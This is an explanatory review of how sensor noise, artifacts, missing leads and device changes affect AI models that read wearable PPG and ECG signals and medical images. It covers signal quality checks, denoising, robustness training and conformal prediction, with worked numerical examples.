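Smartwatches and pulse oximeters record a photoplethysmogram (PPG), an optical pulse signal. A small lamp shines light into the skin, usually green in a smartwatch, and a detector measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the vessels under the sensor, and blood absorbs light, so the signal rises and falls once per beat. Software finds the peaks and uses the times between them to calculate the heart rate and its regularity. The pulse is a small variation in a much larger steady signal, so a slight movement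 of the sensor can obscure it.

An ECG measures voltages that the heart produces at the skin. *TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes the small P wave and the tall, sharp QRS complex to the activation of the heart muscle, and the ST segment and T wave to its recovery. The highest point of the QRS complex, the R peak, marks the beat. A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, each showing the heart's activity from a different direction, while a watch or adhesive patch usually records one or two.

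PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* contains recordings of three kinds of ECG noise, which researchers add to clean ECGs to test their models. Ashhad, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) explain the causes in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG*. Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole trace, caused by breathing and body movement. Muscle artifact is fast, jagged noise from contracting muscles. Electrode motion noise comes from changes in the contact between skin and electrode, often because the patient moves. According to PhysioNet, researchers generally consider electrode motion the most troublesome because it can look like an extra heartbeat and simple filters can't easily remove it. Baseline wander is mostly slower than the heart's signal, so a filter that removes slow changes removes most of it. But electrode motion can be as quick as a QRS complex,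 so a filter that removed it would also remove part of the heartbeat.

Movement, outside light and loose contact degrade PPG signals. *Pulse-PPG* (Saha, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings from hospitals, laboratory studies of wearables and daily life. Signal quality falls gradually from hospital to laboratory recordings, then sharply in daily life. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that even among resting people, nearly a third of nighttime wrist recordings were too poor to interpret.

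### Random errors, constant errors and gaps

The usual measure of random noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the signal with the power of the noise in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the signal has ten times the power of the noise. At 6 dB it has about four times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so at 10 dB the noise has about a third of the signal's amplitude. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) takes 10 dB as a realistic level for portable ECGs, based on an earlier estimate of average muscle noise.

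Random error weakens the relation that a model learns between a measurement and an outcome. Suppose the outcome $y$ changes by $\beta$ for each unit of the true measurement $x$, and the sensor records $x^*=x+e$, where the error $e$ is unrelated to $x$ and $y$. A linear model trained on the recorded values learns the slope

$$\beta^*=\frac{\text{Cov}(x^*,y)}{\text{Var}(x^*)}=\beta\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

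where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true values among patients and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the errors. At 6 dB the factor is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and at 0 dB it is 0.5. If 10 extra beats per minute of true resting heart rate add 5 percentage points of risk, a model trained on readings at 6 dB will learn that they add 4.

The weaker slope is correct for readings with that much noise, but it becomes wrong when the noise level changes. A model trained on precise hospital readings would add 5 points for every 10 beats on a watch at 6 dB, where a 10-beat difference corresponds to only 4 points. Its predictions would be too extreme, and recalibration with a slope of 0.8 would correct them. A model trained on the watch and used in the hospital would make predictions that are too close to the average. Averaging four readings with independent errors also helps, because it cuts the noise variance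 to a quarter and raises the factor from 0.8 to 0.94.

The SNR in this formula is that of the number the model uses, which can differ greatly from the SNR of the raw trace. An ECG at 6 dB gives an almost exact heart rate if the software still finds every QRS complex, and a badly wrong one if it doesn't. Measures of heart rate variability, the small changes in timing from beat to beat, are more sensitive to noise. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (2026) cites an experiment in which these measures became increasingly unreliable at 5 dB or below.

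Averaging does not reduce a systematic error, which pushes every reading in the same direction. Pulse oximeters provide a well-known clinical example. They shine red and near-infrared light through the skin and use the PPG at the two wavelengths to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Readings may be biased because melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light strongly, according to *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026). *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* reports that standard devices frequently overestimate saturation by 2% to 4% in patients with darker skin. It links this bias to unnoticed low oxygen levels, less use of supplemental oxygen, and delayed diagnosis and treatment of COVID-19.

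An error of this size matters because doctors act on thresholds. If a patient's true saturation is 90% but the device shows 93%, a rule that calls for action at 92% or below will miss the patient, however many readings the nurse takes. A reading of 93% also implies a higher risk for a patient with darker skin, because the true value is probably lower. A risk model that uses these readings and was trained mostly on patients with light skin will therefore underestimate the risk for patients with darker skin. In the terms used earlier, this is a concept shift between two groups in the same hospital.

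*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five fingertip devices that England's National Health Service had given COVID-19 patients to use at home. It compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples from 903 adults in 24 intensive care units, and measured skin tone with a handheld instrument. All five devices overestimated oxygen saturation when it was low, which is when errors are most dangerous. These patients were critically ill, so the size of the errors may differ in people at home.

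Sensors can also leave gaps in the data. A loose wristband can lose the signal for seconds at a time, and the software then has to fill the gap, mark it or skip it. These gaps rarely occur at random. Sološenko and colleagues note that artifacts are more common during the day, mainly because people move their forearms and shift the device. A system that keeps only clean stretches will therefore record more of the patient's sleep than of their active hours, and may miss rhythm problems brought on by exercise.

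A change of device or firmware affects every later recording, so it acts as a distribution shift. If a model is built for 500 samples per second and a new device sends 250, a heart rate of 70 beats per minute will look like 140 unless someone converts the signal. A firmware update that changes a filter can be harder to notice, because the trace may still look normal to a nurse.

### Wristband artifacts and atrial fibrillation

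Atrial fibrillation makes the pulse irregular, and artifacts can make a regular pulse look irregular too. For example, if a pulse is perfectly steady with 0.8 seconds between beats, and the software misses one beat in a 25-second recording, one measured interval becomes 1.6 seconds. A common measure of irregularity, the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals, rises from 0 to about 210 milliseconds.

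Sološenko and colleagues tested how such errors affect two kinds of detector. One was a neural network that read the raw 25-second PPG signal. The other located the pulse peaks and calculated seven measures of how irregular the intervals between them were. A small neural network combined these measures with a signal quality index, which was the share of the recording in which the pulses matched a normal template.

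The researchers trained both detectors on wrist recordings from 34 patients in cardiac rehabilitation after a heart attack, 15 with atrial fibrillation and 19 without. For testing, they generated 10,000 signals with atrial fibrillation and 10,000 without, using beat timings from real ECGs. They then added four types of artifact, lasting 4, 8 or 12 seconds, which made 260,000 signals including the clean originals.

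The artifacts were filtered random noise, with strengths and frequencies modeled on real wrist recordings. Device displacement, in which the sensor shifts on the skin, was the strongest, with fluctuations up to ten times the size of a normal pulse. Forearm motion caused slower drift and background noise, hand motion caused short, abrupt changes, and poor contact was the weakest. The results for 12-second artifacts, which cover almost half of the recording, were:

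| Artifact (12 seconds) | Raw-signal network: sensitivity | Raw-signal network: specificity | Rhythm-feature detector: sensitivity | Rhythm-feature detector: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Device displacement | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Forearm motion | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Hand motion | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Poor contact | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

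Device displacement lowered sensitivity by 0.52 for the raw-signal network and 0.31 for the rhythm-feature detector. The network mostly failed by missing atrial fibrillation, and its specificity hardly changed. The rhythm-feature detector also raised more false alarms, especially with poor contact. If 2% of recordings came from people in atrial fibrillation, 24% of its alerts would be correct on clean signals, but only 6% with 12 seconds of poor contact.

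The network-based detector's performance dropped abruptly even with short artifacts and then changed less as they got longer, while the rhythm-feature detector got worse gradually as artifacts got longer. With 4 seconds of device displacement, the network's error rate was two to four times as high, depending on the threshold.

The researchers then let each detector withhold a decision when its output was uncertain, using conformal prediction, which sets the cutoff for uncertainty from signals with known answers. With 12 seconds of device displacement, the network missed 60% of atrial fibrillation cases, but the method marked only 6% of its outputs as uncertain, compared with 34% of the rhythm-feature detector's. Across all artifact types and durations, discarding uncertain cases removed 36% to 64% of the rhythm-feature detector's false positives but only 6% to 12% of the network's.

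One likely reason is that only the rhythm-feature detector had a signal quality index as an input. A low index could push its output toward the middle of the scale, which the method treats as uncertain. The network had only the signal. Its output reflects which of the two rhythms the signal resembles more, based on patterns learned in training, so an artifact that resembles neither can still produce an output far from the middle.

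Scaling may have made this worse. The researchers divided each signal by its standard deviation before giving it to the network. If an artifact ten times as large as the pulse fills half of the recording, the standard deviation becomes about seven times as large, and the clean pulses in the other half shrink to a seventh of their usual height. The network may then miss the irregular beats, even though they are still in the signal. Sološenko and colleagues also think that the size of the artifact explains the damage. Elsewhere they suggest that the network treats both artifacts and atrial fibrillation as different from a normal pulse, but that would lead to false alarms, and the main failure was missed cases.

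The network's outputs ranged from 0.16 to 1, so it never gave atrial fibrillation a probability near zero and was not overconfident in the usual sense. The contrast between the detectors also depends on how often the true answer must be among those the method allows. The researchers set this target at 90% of clean signals. The network was wrong on about 11% of clean signals, so always giving a single answer would almost meet the target, and only outputs very close to 0.5 counted as uncertain. With a target of 95%, the method marked 27% of the network's clean signals as uncertain and only 2% of the rhythm-feature detector's.

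Simulation let the researchers control the type and length of each artifact, which is difficult with real wrist recordings because they already contain noise. But the simulated signals leave out changes in the pulse caused by breathing, cold or stress. The detectors were also trained on real signals but tested on simulated ones, and that difference may have caused some of the errors.

Another weakness is that the roughly 45,000 signals with atrial fibrillation in the training and validation sets came from only 15 people. The patients were mostly older and all had heart disease, and the researchers warn that results could differ for younger people, other skin tones and other sensors. The exact losses are therefore less reliable than the finding that the two detectors fail in different ways.

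### Noise that models absorb and noise that imitates disease

Many ECG models lose little accuracy when researchers add random noise. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepArrhythmia*, tested a system that labels each heartbeat as normal or as one of three abnormal types. They added either Gaussian noise, which is random at every instant, or baseline wander, a slow drift in the signal, to 400 ECG segments containing 5,374 beats. The F1 score over all beats was 0.848 on clean signals, 0.841 with Gaussian noise at 12 dB, and 0.820 with Gaussian noise at 6 dB. Baseline wander at 6 dB lowered it only to 0.843, because the system filters out slow drift before analyzing the signal.

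The loss was larger than average for abnormal beats. At 6 dB of Gaussian noise, the F1 score fell from 0.916 to 0.899 for normal beats and from 0.848 to 0.755 for ventricular beats, which start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors recognize ventricular beats largely by their shape, which noise distorts more than their timing.

Li and colleagues also gave the system the correct positions of the R peaks, so noise could not create false beats or hide real ones. They studied those errors separately by inserting false peaks into gaps between real beats. The system labeled 63% of the false peaks as abnormal beats and 35% as normal. The false peaks also made the system mislabel nearby real beats, lowering the F1 score for supraventricular beats (early beats from above the ventricles) by 0.30.

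Electrode motion can produce false QRS complexes and make software miss real ones, so *ARTA* (2026) tested a method for measuring the time between beats with this kind of noise, at SNRs down to −2 dB. Gaussian noise at the same SNR would spread its power over the whole recording, while electrode motion can concentrate it in a few sharp spikes that resemble heartbeats. The SNR alone therefore doesn't show how much harm noise will do. An adversarial perturbation can do harm at a much higher SNR because an attacker calculates its shape to change the model's output.

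Jia and colleagues compared ten ECG models on PTB-XL, a public collection of German hospital ECGs, and found that slow drift in the signal reduced performance more than random noise did. They measured performance by the macro F1 score, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random noise at about 14 dB lowered the scores of nine models by roughly one point or less and the tenth by 3.3 points. Slow drift lowered scores by between 5 and 47 points, and one standard network fell from 72 to 30.

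The researchers added the drift after the filter that normally removes it, so the result shows what happens without that filter. A device maker could cause the same problem by changing the filter in an update. The drift was also much stronger than the random noise, at about 3 dB, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two. Random noise was not harmless everywhere, since one model lost 13 points on ECGs from a collection in the US state of Georgia.

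Studies of real noise have found different effects on the detection of atrial fibrillation. *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) tested a model on 12-lead ECGs that experts had labeled for noise. The model still identified atrial fibrillation well when several leads were noisy, though with slightly more false positives and false negatives. Baseline drift made almost no difference. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that accuracy in distinguishing atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm fell with signal quality.

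The results may differ because the second model used a single lead, while a 12-lead model can rely on the leads that are still clean. The second study's quality measure could also contribute. It scored noise by how far a recording departed from what a model of clean ECGs predicted, so an unusual but clean heartbeat might also receive a low quality score.

### Hospital ECG models on handheld and patch devices

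Compared with a 12-lead hospital ECG, a single-lead device records fewer leads, places the electrodes differently, uses cheaper hardware and works without a technician to notice a bad trace. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) trained seven published ECG foundation models to recognize diagnoses on 12-lead hospital ECGs, then tested them without further training on single-lead recordings from a handheld device and an adhesive patch.

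On a broad set of hospital tests with all 12 leads, the models had average AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.90. For heart rhythms and extra beats, their AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 on the handheld recordings and from 0.48 to 0.70 on the patch recordings, so several models were no better than chance. The hospital tests covered many other diagnoses, so the gap between the two sets of AUROCs is not an exact measure of how much performance fell on the devices.

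The researchers removed 10 or 11 leads from hospital ECGs and changed nothing else. The average AUROC fell by 0.12 to 0.35, depending on the model and the remaining leads. Much of the loss on real devices could therefore come from missing leads, even without extra noise.

The remaining lead often contains enough information for the diagnosis, but the models can't use it well. Coppola and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which teams trained models specifically for two leads, and scores differed by less than 2% from those with 12 leads. That competition covered only 30 conditions that doctors diagnose from the ECG itself. Six of the seven foundation models, however, have 12 fixed inputs, so the researchers had to fill the empty ones with zeros, which look the same as a flat trace from a detached electrode.

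The patch's lead doesn't match any of the standard 12, so the researchers tried its signal in each of the 12 input positions. Depending on the position, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 for a model called ECGFounder and from 0.50 to 0.82 for another, ST-MEM.

Alert thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. The researchers chose thresholds that gave 90% specificity on hospital ECGs and used them unchanged on the handheld recordings. Four models flagged almost every recording as atrial fibrillation, with specificities between 0% and 6%. The other three detected at most 11% of the true cases.

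ECG-JEPA ranked handheld recordings for atrial fibrillation well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but with the threshold set for hospital ECGs, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was about 50%, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy rose to 80% when the researchers chose the threshold on hospital ECGs reduced to the one lead that the handheld device approximates. A developer could use this method without any labeled recordings from the device.

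Coppola and colleagues also built their own model, RELAY, which processes only the leads that a device records and does not require them to be identified. They trained it on 9.2 million ECGs with randomly chosen subsets of leads. Its AUROC was 0.88 on the handheld recordings, higher than that of any of the seven models, and 0.82 on the patch recordings, higher than the seven models' averages over all positions.

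RELAY differs from the other models in its training data and design, so its advantage over them could have several causes. In a more controlled test, the researchers compared versions of RELAY that either left out missing leads or filled them with zeros, in training and in use. Filling them with zeros lowered the AUROC by about 0.06, mostly because of its effect in use.

Even RELAY needs a new threshold on a new device. With the hospital threshold, its specificity for atrial fibrillation was 41% on the handheld recordings and 73% on the patch recordings, instead of the intended 90%. The two device collections cover only rhythms and extra beats, so most of the other diagnoses were not tested on real devices.

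### Corrupted scans and photographs

Medical images have their own kinds of noise. Metal implants cause streaks in CT scans, ultrasound images contain shadows, and an endoscope's light reflects off wet tissue. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) simulates 40 kinds of corruption across eight types of imaging. Twelve are general, such as blur, random noise and JPEG compression, and 28 imitate faults of a particular type of imaging. Each has up to five levels of severity, set by how similar the corrupted image remains to the original.

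They tested two models that outline structures in images, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, after adapting them in different ways. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones, which takes less memory. They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the correct outline by the total area the two covered, so 1 is a perfect match. Corruption lowered this score by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning.

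Most of that difference came from SAM-Med2D, whose average loss under the 12 general corruptions was 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning. For MedSAM, the average losses were 0.025 and 0.021. LoRA also gave worse outlines on clean images. For brain tumors, for example, MedSAM scored 0.76 with LoRA and 0.88 with full fine-tuning. These results are a good reason to test a LoRA-adapted model on corrupted images before using it, but they do not show that LoRA always makes models fragile.

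Nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions in these tests were specific to one type of imaging, including movement during retinal scans and reflections in endoscopy. A test with only general blur and noise would miss them. However, the outlining tests used only 19 kinds of corruption, so a top 15 includes most of them.

Cui and colleagues also tested three medical models (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma-1.5) and two general ones (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash) on answering questions about images. Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67%, but its accuracy fell by 36 percentage points on corrupted ones. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by about 6 points from 50%, and MedGemma's fell by about 3. These results apply only to the versions tested, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer general models.

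GPT-4o-mini was nearly as stable as the medical models, so these figures do not establish a general gap between the two groups. The paper also reports that the most damaging corruptions lowered accuracy by about 8 points, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's loss. Even if the other two models lost nothing, the losses of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma would give an average of 9 points over all five, so the 8-point figure may exclude Gemini.

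The models did much worse when they had to mark the location of a structure with a box. After LoRA training for this task, MedGemma placed 65% of its boxes correctly on clean images and 22% on corrupted ones. MedGemma-1.5 fell from 69% to 29%. The general models scored between 0% and 10% even on clean images, but they had not been trained for the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about how medical and general models differ. The researchers did not try full fine-tuning here, so LoRA may have caused the losses, or placing a box may require finer detail than answering a question. Image captions changed very little under corruption, perhaps because a general description of a scan depends less on fine detail.

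## Checking signal quality, removing noise and withholding predictions

A wearable device can test a recording before a model uses it, clean it if the damage is moderate, and withhold the prediction if the result is still doubtful. Each of these steps can remove the evidence of disease that the device is meant to find.

### Checking contact, movement and the waveform

*High-Reliability Signal Quality Validation for Biosignals Using Sensor Fusion and Software Indices* (Adams, 2026) describes a system for wearable ECGs that starts with the simplest checks. An accelerometer near the electrodes measures movement, and a heartbeat fails if the variance of acceleration during that beat exceeds 0.05 m²/s⁴. The device also passes a tiny alternating current through the electrodes, and the beat fails if the impedance (resistance to that current) reaches 10 kΩ, a sign of poor contact. Optical sensors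 have no electrodes, so software must infer contact from the amount of light that returns or the size of the pulse.

These checks do not detect muscle noise or electrical interference. Software therefore goes on to calculate signal quality indices, numbers that describe how usable a stretch of signal is. One index tests whether each beat comes at a plausible time. If $RR_k$ is the interval before beat $k$ and $\widetilde{RR}$ is the median of recent intervals, the beat fails when

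$$\big|RR_k-\widetilde{RR}\big|>0.5\,\widetilde{RR}.$$

This check catches a missed beat, which doubles the interval, but not noise that distorts the waveform between correctly timed beats. Adams's version also rejects any interval longer than 1.2 seconds, so it would discard many good beats from a healthy person with a resting heart rate below 50.

A second index compares the power at frequencies typical of a heartbeat with the power at higher frequencies:

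$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{power from 1 to 39 Hz}}{\text{power above 40 Hz}}.$$

Adams requires an index of at least 10 dB, but the formula counts everything between 1 and 39 Hz as signal. Electrode motion produces much of its power in that range, so a violent movement can raise the index.

A third index, bSQI, measures how well two beat-detection programs agree. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework*, describe it among earlier methods. One common form is

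$$\text{bSQI}=\frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_1+N_2-N_{\text{both}}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of beats each program finds and $N_{\text{both}}$ the number they both find. If one program finds 12 beats, the other finds 10, and they agree on 9, the index is 9/13, or 0.69. An irregular rhythm does not lower it as long as both programs find the beats. But both may mistake the same spike for a beat, and the index ignores the smaller waves that doctors use to diagnose a heart attack. *Evaluation of Real-Time Preprocessing Methods in AI-Based ECG Signal Analysis* (2025) cites an analysis in which indices based on beat detectors performed best and were easy to implement.

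Adams combined six checks into one score, giving more weight to those that were more accurate alone:

| Check | Accuracy alone | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 84% | 1.00 |
| Electrode contact | 78% | 0.75 |
| Timing of beats | 75% | 0.50 |
| Similarity to a template beat | 90% | 1.25 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 82% | 0.75 |
| Slow baseline drift | 86% | 0.75 |

A beat counts as usable if the weights of the checks it passes add up to at least 3 out of 5. The combined score agreed with expert labels on 98.1% of 8,644 beats. Accepting every beat would have been right about 71% of the time, and the timing check alone is only slightly more accurate than that.

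All 20 participants were healthy, and the system's weights could lead it to reject abnormal beats in patients. If a patient moves slightly and a normal beat fails only the movement check, the beat scores 4 and the system keeps it. An early beat from the heart's lower chambers has a different shape, so it can fail the template check too. With the same noise, it then scores 2.75 and the system rejects it. Adams recommends turning off the timing check when the aim is to find rhythm disorders, but this beat would still fail unless the system also had templates for abnormal beats, which Adams recommends too.

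Quality checks can also lose accuracy on new data. Adams cites a rule-based method that had a specificity of about 97% on its developers' recordings. When other researchers rebuilt it and tested it on three other datasets, its average specificity was 58%.

### Abnormal rhythms rejected as noise

*Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady, 2026) measured how often a quality model rejects good recordings of abnormal rhythms. The paper was published in September 2026 but reports a bachelor's project from 2022. The training data were 40,000 ten-second recordings from a study of 24 people who wore a single-lead ECG device, 21 of whom had atrial fibrillation. Half of the recordings were labelled clean and half noisy, using a set of rules and template matching. The researchers turned each recording into an image of its frequencies over time and trained an image classifier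 to tell clean recordings from noisy ones.

On recordings that cardiologists had labeled, the model detected 215 of 221 noisy ones and wrongly rejected 128 of 1,381 clean ones. The researchers then ran it on a collection of 10,247 hospital ECGs that they describe as clean, so ideally it would have kept them all:

| Rhythm | Recordings | Kept as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Slow but otherwise normal | 3,889 | 93% |
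| Normal | 1,826 | 91% |
| Fast but otherwise normal | 1,568 | 83% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,780 | 66% |
| Atrial flutter | 445 | 63% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 587 | 59% |

In a second hospital collection, the model kept 91% of normal recordings but only 58% of those with paced beats and 51% of those with a nonspecific delay in ventricular conduction. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model misclassifies unusual wave shapes as noise, while a change in heart rate alone has little effect.

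A lack of atrial fibrillation in the training data cannot explain the result, since most of the people recorded had it. The change of setting probably made the problem worse. Even if all 128 clean recordings that the model rejected in the first test had shown atrial fibrillation, it would have rejected 17% of recordings with that rhythm, compared with 34% in the hospital collection. Some of the hospital ECGs may have contained real noise, but that would explain the gap only if noise were far more common in atrial fibrillation than in normal rhythm.

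A program that used this model as a filter would also underestimate how common atrial fibrillation is. If 2% of recordings showed atrial fibrillation and the rest were normal, about 1.5% of the recordings that passed the filter would show it. Hu and colleagues warn of the same problem, because datasets for training quality models contain few ECGs from sick people.

### Filters and learned denoisers

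Simple filters remove frequencies outside the range of the heartbeat. They work poorly against movement in a PPG, because a person's arm can swing about as often as the heart beats. Learned denoisers are designed to separate the pulse from the movement by shape. To train one, developers add noise to clean recordings and have a network reproduce the originals.

Hu and colleagues trained one network to grade an ECG's quality, locate the noise and remove it. A device would use good recordings as they are, denoise medium-quality ones and discard bad ones. On very noisy signals, the denoiser raised the average signal-to-noise ratio from −2 dB to 12 dB.

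The denoiser was less useful on signals that were already nearly clean, with an SNR of 16 to 18 dB. The paper reports a slight improvement, to 18.4 dB, but also an average error of 15.5% of the signal's amplitude. By the paper's formulas, that error corresponds to only about 16.2 dB, which would mean that the denoiser made these signals slightly worse overall. A device that denoised every recording could therefore degrade some of its cleanest ones.

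A denoiser can also make a waveform look better while removing the irregularity that identifies atrial fibrillation. Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *A multitask Transformer-VAE framework for robust PPG denoising and atrial fibrillation screening*, compared their new denoiser with three older designs on PPG signals with added artifacts. In atrial fibrillation, the older designs estimated heart rate slightly better, with average errors of about 4.5 beats per minute against 5.5 for the new model. But the older designs had larger errors in a standard measure of beat-to-beat irregularity, at 57 to 70 milliseconds against 46. In normal rhythm, the new model's average error in irregularity was 105 milliseconds, enough to make a steady pulse look irregular.

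Zhang and Yuan's model avoids some of this danger because its classifier does not use the cleaned signal. A transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of a sequence, compresses ten seconds of PPG into 64 numbers. The model uses these to derive 24 numbers for rebuilding the clean signal and 8 for detecting atrial fibrillation. The part that rebuilds the signal is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which represents each signal by a range of plausible values instead of a single point. Training on both tasks together encourages the shared part of the network to retain information about the true pulse.

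The researchers trained the model on data from 63 patients, using simulated movement, simulated poor contact and random noise. On 35 intensive care patients from another database, it had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for a version trained only to classify. When they added noise to the test signals, the lowest AUROC was 0.87.

The true gain from denoising may be smaller or larger than these figures. Three simplified versions that kept the denoising task had slightly higher AUROCs than the full model (0.915 to 0.924) but lower specificity. In another experiment, which varied the weight of the denoising task in training, the AUROC was 0.85 at weights of 0.3 and 0.9 but 0.68 at 0.6. Such a large, irregular change suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, and 35 patients are too few to determine how much denoising helps.

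Bench (2026), in *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis*, tested a generative denoiser, which can add realistic details that were not in the original signal. Random noise lowered the AUROC of an atrial fibrillation detector from 0.84 to 0.75, and denoising raised it to 0.80. The test used only simple random noise, so it provides little evidence about how well the denoiser handles noise caused by movement.

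*From wrist to heart*, a review of wearable ECGs, describes a denoiser that raised the accuracy of heartbeat detection from 61% to 92%. It also notes that most denoising studies measure the signal, so it is uncertain whether cleaner waveforms reduce false alerts or improve treatment decisions.

### Training models to tolerate bad signals

Developers can train the diagnostic model on corrupted copies of their data instead of cleaning the signal. They add noise to a recording but keep its diagnosis, so the model learns which features survive the noise. This adds no computation when the model is in use, but it prepares the model only for noise like that in the copies. Very strong noise can also erase the evidence for the diagnosis, which trains the model to give diagnoses that the recording does not support.

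*TolerantECG* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to missing leads. It trains a "student" network on about 800,000 hospital ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients. The student receives a badly damaged ECG and learns to represent it as a "teacher" network represents a better version. One teacher is for missing leads and receives at least 6 of the 12, while the student may receive only one. The other teacher is for noise and receives the original ECG or a filtered copy, while the student receives copies with noise at −10 to 0 dB. Training alternates between the two teachers. The student also learns to match each ECG with a text description of its waveform.

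The researchers then trained TolerantECG and several other models to assign 71 labels to ECGs from PTB-XL, using original and damaged copies. The closest competitor in most tests was ECG-FM, an earlier model designed to work with missing leads. The AUROCs were:

| Test ECGs | TolerantECG | ECG-FM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.915 | 0.874 |
| Leads missing | 0.903 | 0.870 |
| Noisy | 0.912 | 0.869 |
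| Leads missing and noisy | 0.893 | 0.861 |

TolerantECG was more accurate than ECG-FM in every condition, but the combined damage lowered its score more (0.022 against 0.013), so its advantage comes from higher accuracy on undamaged signals. With missing leads, the two models were about equal on five broad diagnostic groups, and ECG-FM was slightly better on heart rhythms.

Noise alone hardly affected TolerantECG, even though the noise was at least as powerful as the signal in the leads that received it. But each lead had only a 50% chance of receiving noise, so on average half the leads stayed clean. A watch that records only a single, noisy lead would be a harder test. The noise also came from the same public database in training and testing.

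Another remedy is to give the model a second sensor. For *Motion-Robust Multimodal Fusion of PPG and Accelerometer Signals* (2025), Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues recorded about 1,000 hours of data from 49 elderly heart patients in a Finnish hospital. Their network uses both the wrist PPG and the accelerometer to classify each 30-second window as atrial fibrillation, normal rhythm or another rhythm. The researchers kept every window, however poor. Adding the accelerometer raised the AUROC, averaged over the three classes, by 4.3%. The AUROC was above 0.83 in the calmest tenth of windows and about 0.76 in the tenth with the most movement.

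Detectors based on a single measure of irregularity did much worse as movement increased, and two of the three fell below 0.60. The rhythm-feature detector that Sološenko and colleagues tested did better, but it also used a signal quality index. Zhao and colleagues' test group included only six patients with atrial fibrillation. If those patients also moved less than the others, the network could have used movement to help identify the condition.

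Adding a second sensor uses more power, and its data must be aligned in time with the PPG. Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba (2026), in *From Biosignals to Bedside*, warn that lost data packets can misalign two signals, so the model may pair a movement with the wrong pulse.

Developers who cannot retrain a model can average its predictions over several slightly altered copies of each recording. Fattahi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Inference-Time Augmentation Framework in Physiological Signals*, tested this on five PPG datasets. Averaging improved AUROC by up to 8.5% for one kind of model and 0.7% for another, using four to seven copies on average. In a dataset where they compared levels of signal quality, cleaner signals benefited more. Altering an already badly damaged signal added little useful information.

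### How conformal prediction decides when to abstain

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers. Its cutoff comes from recordings with known answers that were not used to train the model. Suppose a developer has nine such recordings. For each one, the nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true rhythm, so a high score means a bad prediction. In order, the scores are

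$$0.02,\ 0.05,\ 0.08,\ 0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.40,\ 0.70.$$

The developer wants the set to contain the true rhythm at least 90% of the time. With $n$ recordings and a target of $\gamma$, the cutoff is the $m$-th smallest score, where

$$m=\lceil (n+1)\gamma\rceil=\lceil 10\times 0.9\rceil=9.$$

The ninth score is 0.70, so the set for a new recording includes every answer with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.90, the set contains only atrial fibrillation, and the device reports it. If the probability is 0.55, the set contains both atrial fibrillation and its absence, and the device withholds a decision. With a target of 80%, the cutoff would be the eighth score, 0.40. Neither answer would then qualify at a probability of 0.55, so the set would be empty and the device would again withhold a decision.

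The guarantee depends on the new recording being exchangeable with the nine old ones. If it is, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the highest old score.

Noise breaks this assumption because it changes the scores. If a loose sensor lowers the probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.90 to 0.10 in a patient who has it, the prediction set contains only "no atrial fibrillation", and the device gives a definite wrong answer. Sološenko and colleagues set their cutoff using only artifact-free signals, so the 90% target does not apply to signals with artifacts. Including noisy recordings when setting the cutoff would help only while the amount and type of noise stayed the same. A new hospital or patient group can also break the assumption, and so can taking many calibration windows from a few people,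 since windows from the same person resemble each other.

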